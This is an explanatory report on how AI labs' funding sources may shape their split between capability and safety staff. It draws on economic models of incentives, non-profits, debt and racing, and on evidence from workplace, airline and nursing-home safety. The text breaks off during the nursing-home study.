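# How the funding of AI labs affects their split between capability and safety staff

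## How AI labs are funded and who counts as safety staff

AI labs are organisations that train large, general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their capability staff work mainly on making models more powerful or more useful, and their safety staff work mainly on reducing the harm that models may do. A lab's managers decide how many people and how much computing power ("compute") go to each kind of work. The lab's funders have differing interests in that decision. A philanthropist who gave money for safe AI, a cloud company that sells the lab its compute and a pension fund that holds its shares would probably each divide the next hundred hires differently. It is hard to say how much a lab's sources of funding affect the split, mostly because there is little data.

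Labs rarely publish how many of their staff work on safety. Olson (2026) compared staffing at AI companies for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, but could offer only what she called a "rough estimate". There are also very few labs to compare, and a lab's funding rarely changes without other things changing too. A company that takes ten billion dollars from a new investor tends to hire hundreds of people, launch products and gain competitors within the same year or two. If safety staff then become a smaller share of its workforce, the cause may be the investor, the product launch, or a job market with more engineers than safety researchers.

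### Where the money comes from

Donors expect no financial return. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab funded by donations. A non-profit may run a surplus but may not pay it out to owners, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. The board members of an American charity cannot take a share of its earnings either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. A donor expects the lab to stick to its stated purpose and can stop giving if it does not. But it is hard to raise enough from donations to fund a large lab. In 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the lab set up a for-profit subsidiary to help it expand, and Microsoft invested the first billion dollars.

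Venture capitalists buy shares in young private companies. They accept that many will fail, and they need the successes to pay very large returns when they are sold or listed on a stock exchange. The legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that founders, investors or both usually control such a company through board seats and veto rights. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, grew with this kind of funding. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* traces its rounds from $124 million in May 2021 to $65 billion in May 2026. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the 2021 round, is also a well-known donor to AI safety research, so investors' motives are not always purely financial.

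A strategic investor also sells to the lab, buys from it or competes with it. According to Weiss, such companies want early access to technology and talent, new markets for their own products, and information about possible later deals. In February 2026, for example, Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion, most of it conditional. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) reports that, in return, OpenAI extended a $38 billion arrangement with Amazon's cloud business by another $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute one of OpenAI's business products. The extension alone is worth twice the maximum investment. Such an investor can do well even if its shares in the lab do not, so Weiss doubts that a cap on investors' profits would restrain it much.

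Convertible notes start as loans and turn into shares on agreed conditions. The holder can claim repayment as a lender if the company does badly, or share in its gains as an owner if it does well. These notes also make a lab's accounts hard to read. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* attributes $72.4 billion of it to financial instruments that can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders of these instruments. Accounting rules required it to book the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. Its operating loss was $693 million, and the much larger net loss is not evidence that it had to economise on safety research. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 could also change form, because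 it would become debt unless the company changed its legal structure.

Ordinary lenders expect interest and repayment on fixed dates, and they gain nothing extra if the lab becomes more valuable. Their contracts may include covenants, which are conditions that limit what the borrower can do. Debt has so far been a small part of OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, it also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it had not drawn on, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of its listing that the company would like to use debt at some point, Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

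Purchase commitments determine years ahead how a lab will spend much of its money, though they bring none in. The seller, usually a cloud or chip company, builds data centres because it expects to be paid. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing capacity and related facilities, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in slightly less than the $69.8 billion due, but revenue was still growing fast and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has contracts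 worth $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft that it must honour whether or not it uses the capacity.

Such commitments could either hurt or help safety research. In a bad year a lab cannot easily buy less compute, so salaries are among the few costs left to cut, and safety researchers may be at risk because they bring in little revenue. But when customers leave some of the compute idle, the lab can lend it to safety researchers at almost no extra cost.

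Some labs belong to a larger company and receive their budget from it. The parent expects better products, new revenue or both, and its managers, unlike outside shareholders, can set the lab's headcount directly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had a parent since the rocket company SpaceX acquired it earlier in 2026. SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, and Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that much of this came from renting compute to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. xAI's own capability and safety researchers can't use the chips that SpaceX rents out.

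Investors who buy public shares expect the price to rise, and can sell on any trading day if it does not. They may get little formal control. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, but its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The remaining source of funding is customers, who paid Anthropic $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers get no votes, but the wish to keep them also puts pressure on a lab.

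### The main labs in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The other large labs are part of conventional companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute that trains and publishes its own language models, is this report's example of a lab funded by donations.

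| Lab | Legal form | Main sources of money | Who appoints the board or sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, still private | Venture and strategic investors, customers | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares in October 2025, appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Venture, strategic and public investors, customers | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from shareholders, elects four of seven directors |
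| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | Alphabet's budget | Alphabet's management |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a public company since June 2026 | SpaceX's budget | SpaceX's management |
| Meta | AI teams inside a public company | Meta's budget, mostly from advertising | Meta's management |
| Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit | Gifts originating with its founder, Paul Allen, and research grants | Its own board |

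The 26% figure for the OpenAI Foundation's stake is probably out of date, because OpenAI has sold many new shares since October 2025 and new shares normally dilute old ones. NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value* that OpenAI had closed about $11 billion of its most recent round, which valued it at $1.25 trillion. The foundation's power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, so dilution does not reduce it.

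These rows depend on one another, which is a bigger problem for any comparison. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, sells Anthropic compute and rents compute from SpaceX. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 and bought Anthropic shares privately when Anthropic listed. If two labs share a large investor and staff their safety teams similarly, they hardly count as two separate observations. The donor-funded lab differs from the others in size as well as in funding, so comparing it with OpenAI would not separate the effects of the two.

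### Capability, safety and dual-use work

Capability work includes training a model to write longer and more reliable programs, while safety work includes testing, before release, whether users can persuade the model to give instructions for a biological weapon. Much of what labs do is dual-use, meaning that it advances both capability and safety and can be counted as either.

Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that improves both usefulness and safety. Staff show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. People tend to prefer correct, clearly written answers, and they can also mark down answers that are insulting or that help with a crime. OpenAI applied this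 method to GPT-3 in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion, and the newly trained models also gave fewer false and toxic answers. An observer could honestly classify the people who did this work as safety staff or as the people who made the product sell.

Published counts have this problem and several others. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had 400 people working on "responsible AI". Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) pointed out that the company described only "more than half" of them as full-time, and that responsibility covers a very wide range of topics. Job titles don't help much either. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a 2024 essay by a critic of the labs, criticises the careers organisation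 80,000 Hours for listing posts at AI labs under "AI safety" that looked more like lobbying or engineering support.

Narrow definitions have the opposite drawback of leaving people out. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the company's "AGI safety" staff had left. The term covers people concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as humans across most tasks. It excludes staff who work on problems such as fraud or harassment by users, and the number of those staff could have risen in the same months. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's own estimate for four labs in 2026 was about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people. The summary doesn't include a definition of safety.

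To use a figure for the share of staff who work on safety, readers need to know which work it includes, how part-time roles are counted and what total it is divided by. Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300, for example, covers the whole company, so safety staff will be a much smaller share of that total than of researchers and engineers alone.

### Four meanings of allocation

Even a perfect count of people would settle only part of the matter. When someone says that a lab "allocates" more to safety, they may mean that it has more safety staff, that safety staff make up a larger share of the total, that safety research gets more compute, or that the people responsible for safety have more authority to delay a release. Take an invented lab before and after a large investment:

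| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 100 | 800 |
| Safety staff among them | 20 | 80 |
| Safety share | 20% | 10% |
| Total compute, in arbitrary units | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Compute for safety research | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Head of safety can delay a release | Yes | No, can only advise |

The lab can truthfully announce that it has quadrupled its safety team and given it ten times the compute, but it is also true that the safety share has halved and that safety's portion of the compute has dropped by four fifths. Each safety researcher now has 12.5 units of compute instead of 5, which is an improvement, but everyone else has gone from about 11 units each to 68. Suppose that 60 of the other 720 people train models on human feedback. If the lab counts them as safety staff, its safety share after the investment rises from 10% to 17.5% without any change in the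 work people do. If it divides the original 80 by all 2,000 employees, including sales staff and lawyers, the share is 4%.

The right measure of safety staffing depends on the concern. Some safety problems need a certain number of good people however large the rest of the company is, so the absolute number matters for those. Where each new model or product needs its own checks, a falling share of safety staff means less thorough checks. Compute limits research that involves experiments on the largest models, because even a bigger team cannot run them on spare machines.

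Authority is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see, because a few people can hold it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board, so a staff count would miss it, yet Business Standard reports that its powers could include halting a new product's release. A lab could also employ several hundred safety researchers without anyone being required to act on their reports.

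Most of the public argument about Anthropic's listing has concerned authority over decisions such as when to release a model. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors would have reason to press the company. Amodei, in remarks on the day of the listing, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a similar worry as his reason for staying private. According to Mint, he said in September 2026 that going public during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. A lab could give way to shareholders on such decisions without moving anyone out of its safety team.

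## What economic theory predicts

Economists developed most of the relevant theory to explain teachers' pay, charities and corporate borrowing, so applying it to AI labs takes some interpretation. The theory gives several reasons why the source of a lab's funding might change how many people work on safety, but they don't all predict a change in the same direction.

### Three rival hypotheses

Some critics of the labs believe that investors who want a return crowd out safety work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, makes a strong version of this argument. It builds on an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder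 may dislike pollution, but she knows her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and sells. The directors foresee this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep control.

According to the same chapter, the main pressure in AI labs comes from employees and suppliers who hold equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". They profit from growth as shareholders do, and they can cripple the lab by withdrawing their labour or compute. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but that would not reduce this stronger pressure. The chapter is about companies' missions and does not count staff. But if it is right, each round of hiring will favour whatever raises the value of the equity, despite legal protections against shareholders.

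Defenders of commercial funding expect it to enlarge safety work. They argue that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, and that donors can't pay for such models. OpenAI justified its move towards a for-profit structure partly by arguing that donations and investment under its former cap on investors' profits would not cover the cost of developing artificial general intelligence. Customers also demand some degree of safety. A bank, for example, will not let a model talk to its customers if the model might reveal their account details. On this view, a lab that refuses commercial money could have a very high share of safety staff and still achieve little, because its few researchers would be studying models that are years out of date. However, OpenAI's argument about cost shows only that a large lab needs investors, not that safety researchers will get much of the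 money.

Alternatively, funding may matter little compared with competition and the beliefs of a lab's leaders. Investors desperate to buy into a lab may accept little formal control, as those who bought Anthropic's public shares did. Rival labs also want the same customers and watch the same competitors, whoever funds them. If this is right, staffing should change when a lab gets a new chief executive or a rival releases a better model, and a new investor should make little difference.

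These hypotheses can be partly true at the same time. In the earlier example, a lab's safety team quadrupled while its safety share halved. People who expect crowding out can cite the smaller share, and those who expect commercial money to help can cite the new posts.

### Work that is hard to measure

The best-developed argument for crowding out is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a bonus for teachers whose pupils do well on tests. Critics of such bonuses feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

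In the model, an employer pays a worker who divides a limited amount of attention between tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect signal of what the worker does, and can offer a fixed wage, a bonus that depends on the signal, or both. Workers enjoy working up to a point, so they will put in some effort for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks as the employer asks. But if the employer adds a bonus for one task, each hour on the other task means giving up bonus pay. When the two tasks are equally tiring, the worker spends every hour on the task that earns the bonus.

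Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure care and attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for the same person's attention.

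Their formula for the best bonus also covers tasks that help each other. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the numerator of the formula is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from slightly more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is how much more tiring effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The best bonus is smaller when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when they help each other (C₁₂ is negative), because rewarding the measurable task then brings more of the other one too.

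Managers in a lab can measure revenue and scores on capability tests fairly well, but they can't count the accidents that safety researchers prevented. Equity rewards staff mostly for what investors can see, so the model predicts that it will draw attention away from safety research that competes with product work. The model predicts the reverse for some work that serves both safety and products, such as training on human feedback. Commercial incentives could therefore expand some safety work while shrinking other kinds, such as research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

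The employer can also redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to put the tasks that are hardest to measure into one job and the easiest into another, and to offer strong bonuses only in the second. This is a reasonable argument for a separate safety team on ordinary salaries. But separating the teams solves the problem only within each job. The chief executive still decides how many people to hire for each team, and if most of their wealth is in the lab's shares, the same distortion affects that decision.

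Funding can crowd out safety work even when investors care about safety. The employer in the model values both tasks, but still gets too little of the second if it rewards the first too strongly. An employer who understood this would weaken the rewards, so the model predicts crowding out only if funders care little about safety or misjudge the incentives they create. Shares that staff receive only if the lab meets safety targets might help. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies two difficulties with this remedy: whoever measures safety gains a great deal of power over pay, and some harms may appear long after the usual three-year period for such awards.

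### Non-profit status as a promise

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980 that non-profits exist because buyers often can't check what they are paying for. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* describes this idea, known as contract failure, as the leading economic theory of non-profits. For example, parents can't watch a nursery all day, so an owner who keeps the profits gains by hiring cheaper and less competent staff. A non-profit can't pay out profits to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. This removes that gain, so parents have more reason to trust a non-profit.

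*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this idea into a simple model. A founder decides whether the firm will be a non-profit, sells a product, and chooses its quality after the sale. No court can verify that quality. Lowering it saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. The owner of an ordinary company keeps all the money saved, while the founder of a non-profit can spend it only on benefits such as better offices or shorter hours, which are worth less than cash.

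Suppose cutting a corner saves $100, but the damage to the founder's reputation and conscience feels like losing $70. The owner of a company keeps the $100 and so gains $30 overall. The founder of a non-profit can take the saving only as benefits such as office comforts, which they value at $50, so they would lose $20 and don't cut the corner. In the model, the owner lowers quality until c′(q) = b, where c′(q) is the saving from one more small cut and b is the personal damage it does. The founder of a non-profit stops at a higher quality, where d × c′(q) = b and d, the value to the founder of a dollar's worth of benefits, is less than one. Customers expect this higher quality and pay more for it, so even a completely selfish founder may prefer non-profit status.

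The model also predicts that donations and investment will affect quality differently. A gift to a non-profit pays for some office comforts, which makes further comforts less tempting and reduces the founder's gain from cutting corners. A company's owner wants the next dollar about as much as the last, so a gift to the company doesn't change quality. If safety is a kind of quality that outsiders can't verify, a million dollars in donations should therefore improve it more than a million dollars of investment. However, donors in the model reduce their gifts by a dollar for every dollar that the non-profit earns elsewhere, so a non-profit lab that began to sell products would probably lose much of its donor funding.

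A lab's promise to remain a non-profit is also weakest when the most money is at stake. Glaeser and Shleifer find that non-profit status becomes less attractive as profits rise, because the founder gives up more by keeping it. The status gives customers no assurance if the founder can take their money, convert the firm to a for-profit and keep the profits. A lab that starts as a charity and then develops an enormously valuable product has a strong reason to convert, though the law may limit its ability to do so.

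The comparison with nurseries is also limited because parents pay for the quality of their own child's care, while many possible harms from AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab. Those people can't reward a lab for safety by paying a higher price. Donors could act on their behalf, but so could customers or regulators, and Glaeser and Shleifer treat reputation and competition as substitutes for non-profit status. Luxury carmakers, for example, maintain high quality without being non-profits.

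Other scholars doubt that non-profits deserve the extra trust. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that they are not generally more trustworthy. It rejects the usual comparison of what non-profit and company managers would gain from cheating, because a non-profit manager may gain less than a company owner would and still gain enough to cheat. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) argues that non-profits have weak governance and often come to resemble cooperatives that their workers run for themselves. He found signs that elite staff had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches, although all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. A lab that lives on donations might therefore do whatever its most admired researchers find interesting. If they joined to build powerful models, the donors'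 money could pay for capability work.

### Two effects of debt

A lab that borrows has to pay its lenders before its owners, and this can change which projects the owners want. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) described this effect, now called debt overhang. For example, a lab with no other assets might owe $60 million next year and have the chance to spend $30 million of its owners' money now on research that will bring in $80 million. The research would earn $50 million more than it costs, but the lenders would take the first $60 million of the proceeds. The owners would pay $30 million and get back only $20 million, so they would refuse to fund it.

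In Myers's model, owners invest only if a project is worth more than its cost plus the debt payment. He counts research, recruitment and training among the spending at risk, because a company can choose not to do them. Debt does not discourage investment if it falls due before the company has to decide on the project. Lenders can't solve the problem by writing a duty to invest into the contract, because a court would have to know what the project was worth, and the managers who make that estimate can always give a low one.

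Debt overhang can reduce both capability and safety research, so by itself it predicts a smaller lab but not necessarily a smaller share of safety staff. That share falls if safety research takes longer to pay off than capability research, or if most of its benefits go to people outside the lab. Both conditions seem likely for much safety research, whereas a better coding model can bring in revenue within months. Debt overhang also requires a real risk that the lab won't be able to repay. If a lab has far more cash than debt, the debt gives it no reason to turn down good projects.

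The other effect is risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would gamble with the money. The owner would keep most of the gains, while the lenders would bear nearly all of the losses.

Equal average returns don't remove the temptation. Suppose a lab owes $100 million and can choose between a cautious plan that yields $110 million for certain and a bold plan with an even chance of $220 million or nothing:

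| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average total return | $110 million | $110 million |
| Average left for the owners | $10 million | $60 million |
| Average repaid to the lenders | $100 million | $50 million |

The owners prefer the bold plan by a wide margin. Safety research often does the opposite of that plan, making the worst outcomes less likely without improving the best ones. Much of its financial value would then go to the lenders, so the owners would want too little of it.

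Debt does not necessarily reduce safety work. Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who foresee the gamble will pay less for the company's bonds, so the owners bear the cost in advance. This gives owners a reason to accept covenants that rule out the gamble, and a lender could in principle insist on safety tests. But the lender would care only about harms that threaten repayment. It would lose nothing if a model helped a stranger commit fraud and the lab never had to pay for it.

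Owners can shift risk onto the public even when a lab has no debt. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so other people bear any further losses from a disaster. The public is then in a position rather like that of Jensen and Meckling's lenders, but receives no interest and can't negotiate covenants. Venture capital may add to the problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that venture investors rely on a few very large successes, which gives them a reason to favour risky strategies.

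The same chapter describes two kinds of debt that would reward caution. One is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. The other is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission, leaving the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Either would make it expensive for shareholders to push for a change of purpose. But few investors would want to buy them, and a private lab can't offer them to the general public.

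### Racing between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

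The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

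s = μ / (e × n)

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no disaster, while five teams still face a 60% chance.

More information increases the danger. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when each team learns its own capability, and it is also about 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Although more teams can increase the danger, they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

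This model doesn't include funding. A team with no investors will still cut precautions if it minds losing enough. The leaders of a donor-funded lab who believe that nobody else can be trusted with advanced AI would mind losing a great deal (a high value of e), and they might take as many risks as a company that wants to dominate a market. This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that competition and leaders' beliefs matter more than funding.

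This support is limited, because a model that leaves out funding can't show that funding is unimportant. Investors could change the number of teams by paying for new labs, or change enmity by buying shares in several. Alphabet, for example, has its own lab and a stake in Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic pulls ahead than it would without that stake. The model also assumes one race with one winner, but customers today can choose between several labs and switch when one releases a better AI system. Finally, s measures all precautions, including time spent on pre-release tests, so it is not a measure of staffing.

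### A worked example

An invented lab can illustrate how these mechanisms would affect headcount. The numbers don't come from any real company. The lab has N researchers, and its managers assign c of them to capability and s to safety. They choose the split that gives the highest value of

90 ln c + (5 + 20m) ln s

The natural logarithm, ln, represents diminishing returns, so going from 10 researchers to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. The 90 is the weight on capability work. The 5 is the commercial value of safety to the lab, for example because customers leave after an accident. The letter m is the weight managers put on harm to other people, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight).

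At the best split, moving one more researcher from capability to safety gains as much as it loses. An extra capability researcher adds about 90/c, and an extra safety researcher adds about (5 + 20m)/s. Setting these equal, with c + s = N, gives

safety share = (5 + 20m) / (95 + 20m)

| Invented lab | Researchers | m | Safety staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm to others | 1,000 | 0 | 53 | 5.3% |
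| Gives such harm half weight | 1,000 | 0.5 | 143 | 14.3% |
| Gives it half weight and owes $900 million a year | 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Ignores it, but is twice as large | 2,000 | 0 | 105 | 5.3% |
| Gives it half weight, but is half as large | 500 | 0.5 | 71 | 14.3% |
| Ignores it, but safety is worth twice as much commercially | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Gives it half weight, but competition doubles the weight on capability | 1,000 | 0.5 | 77 | 7.7% |

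If return-seeking investors push m from 0.5 down to 0, the lab loses 90 of its 143 safety researchers. If their money also doubles the size of the lab, it has 105, which is still more than the 71 at a lab half the original size whose managers care about harm to others. To get back to 143 with m = 0, the lab would have to grow to about 2,700 researchers. Investors can therefore reduce the share of safety staff while making the lab larger, and the number of safety staff depends on which effect is larger. The formula can't show whether growth itself changes the share, because it assumes that the share doesn't depend on the lab's size, N.

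If each capability researcher brings in $1 million a year, the lab needs at least 900 of them to cover the $900 million debt, which leaves at most 100 people for safety. Managers with m = 0.5 wanted 143 safety staff, so they must employ 43 fewer than they wanted. Managers with m = 0 wanted only 53, so the debt doesn't affect their choice. In this example, fixed payments restrict only the managers who care about outsiders. The effect also depends on how the lab used the loan. If the borrowed money allowed it to double to 2,000 researchers, it could meet the payments and still employ 286 people on safety, twice as many as before it borrowed.

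Competition shrinks the safety team about as much as the loss of concern for others does. Doubling the weight on capability cuts the team from 143 to 77 with no change in funding or anyone's values. An observer who saw such a fall soon after an investment round might wrongly blame the investor.

The example omits several things that matter in practice. It classes every researcher as either capability or safety staff, although a lab with m = 0 would still hire people for dual-use work that also makes its models safer. It leaves out legal liability. If courts made the lab pay for half of the harm it caused, managers with m = 0 would employ 143 safety researchers purely to save money. It treats the commercial value of safety as fixed, but a real reputation takes years to build and one accident can ruin it. It also assumes that the lab can hire anyone it wants. If only 80 suitable safety researchers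 were willing to join, the lab would employ 80 with or without the debt, and a comparison of the two headcounts would show no effect of debt.

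## Evidence from other industries on ownership, debt and safety

According to economic theory, a company could do either more or less safety work after it borrows or changes hands. Economists have tested some of these predictions in older industries, where many companies have taken on debt or changed owners. They mostly measure injuries, accidents or deaths, because companies seldom track what they spend on safety. Researchers can't assign owners or debts at random, so each result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the new owner or the debt.

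### Debt and shortage of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, using data from 2002 to 2009. For the 7,918 workplaces that appear more than once, they compared injuries at the same site in different years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

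Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries didn't predict later debt, so the accidents probably didn't cause the borrowing. But bad managers might both borrow heavily and neglect maintenance, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, though that pattern disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time.

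Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash a company had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts happened to fall due had trouble refinancing them. Changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses. In each case, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

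In all three comparisons, more cash went with fewer injuries. The estimated change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow was 8.7% for the tax holiday, 11.9% for the credit crisis and 8.4% for the oil price. The method assumes that injuries at the two groups of workplaces would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption looks doubtful for the credit crisis, because the trends already differed before it. The oil comparison includes only 19 oil companies. The tax holiday comparison is the most credible of the three, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces only within the same industry, the estimate stayed the same size but became too imprecise in one of their two statistical models to rule out no effect.

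Their explanation is that safety spending pays off slowly and serious accidents are rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what the money achieves. That makes it easy to cut when cash is short. This resembles the theoretical argument that debt discourages projects with distant returns. However, Filer and Golbe had earlier found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, although their sample was small and they did not compare each company with itself over time.

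*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke loan covenants, which lets lenders intervene in how they operate. Lenders could in theory use this power to demand more safety, but the paper attributes the decline to their pressure to cut costs. Companies that break covenants are often in trouble already, so the result depends on separating the lenders' influence from the effects of that trouble.

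Profits may matter as well as debt. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin in the previous year, which is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. In her model,

expected accidents = departures × exp(−0.969 × margin + other factors)

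The other factors include flight length, experience and the share of flights abroad. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) goes with about 0.969 × 0.076 = 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

This estimate is less than twice its standard error, so it isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that good managers produced both the profits and the safety. But her study had no outside event that changed profits, like the tax holiday in Cohn and Wardlaw's, so she had to assume that nothing else at an airline both lowered its profits one year and caused accidents the next.

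The effect was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. She suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can raise money more easily. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, summarised by BYU, its lead researcher's university, found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. This suggests that an airline just short of its target may be more tempted to cut corners than one that has missed it badly.

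### New owners

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with large loans that the purchased company must repay, and aim to sell them within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their data include about 12,400 for-profit homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674, and 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

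A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that deaths rose by about 2%. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. For each patient, they measured how much further away the nearest private equity home was than the nearest other home. Patients for whom this gap was five miles smaller were 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a private equity home. They were about as ill as other patients, so if they died more often, the type of home was probably responsible.

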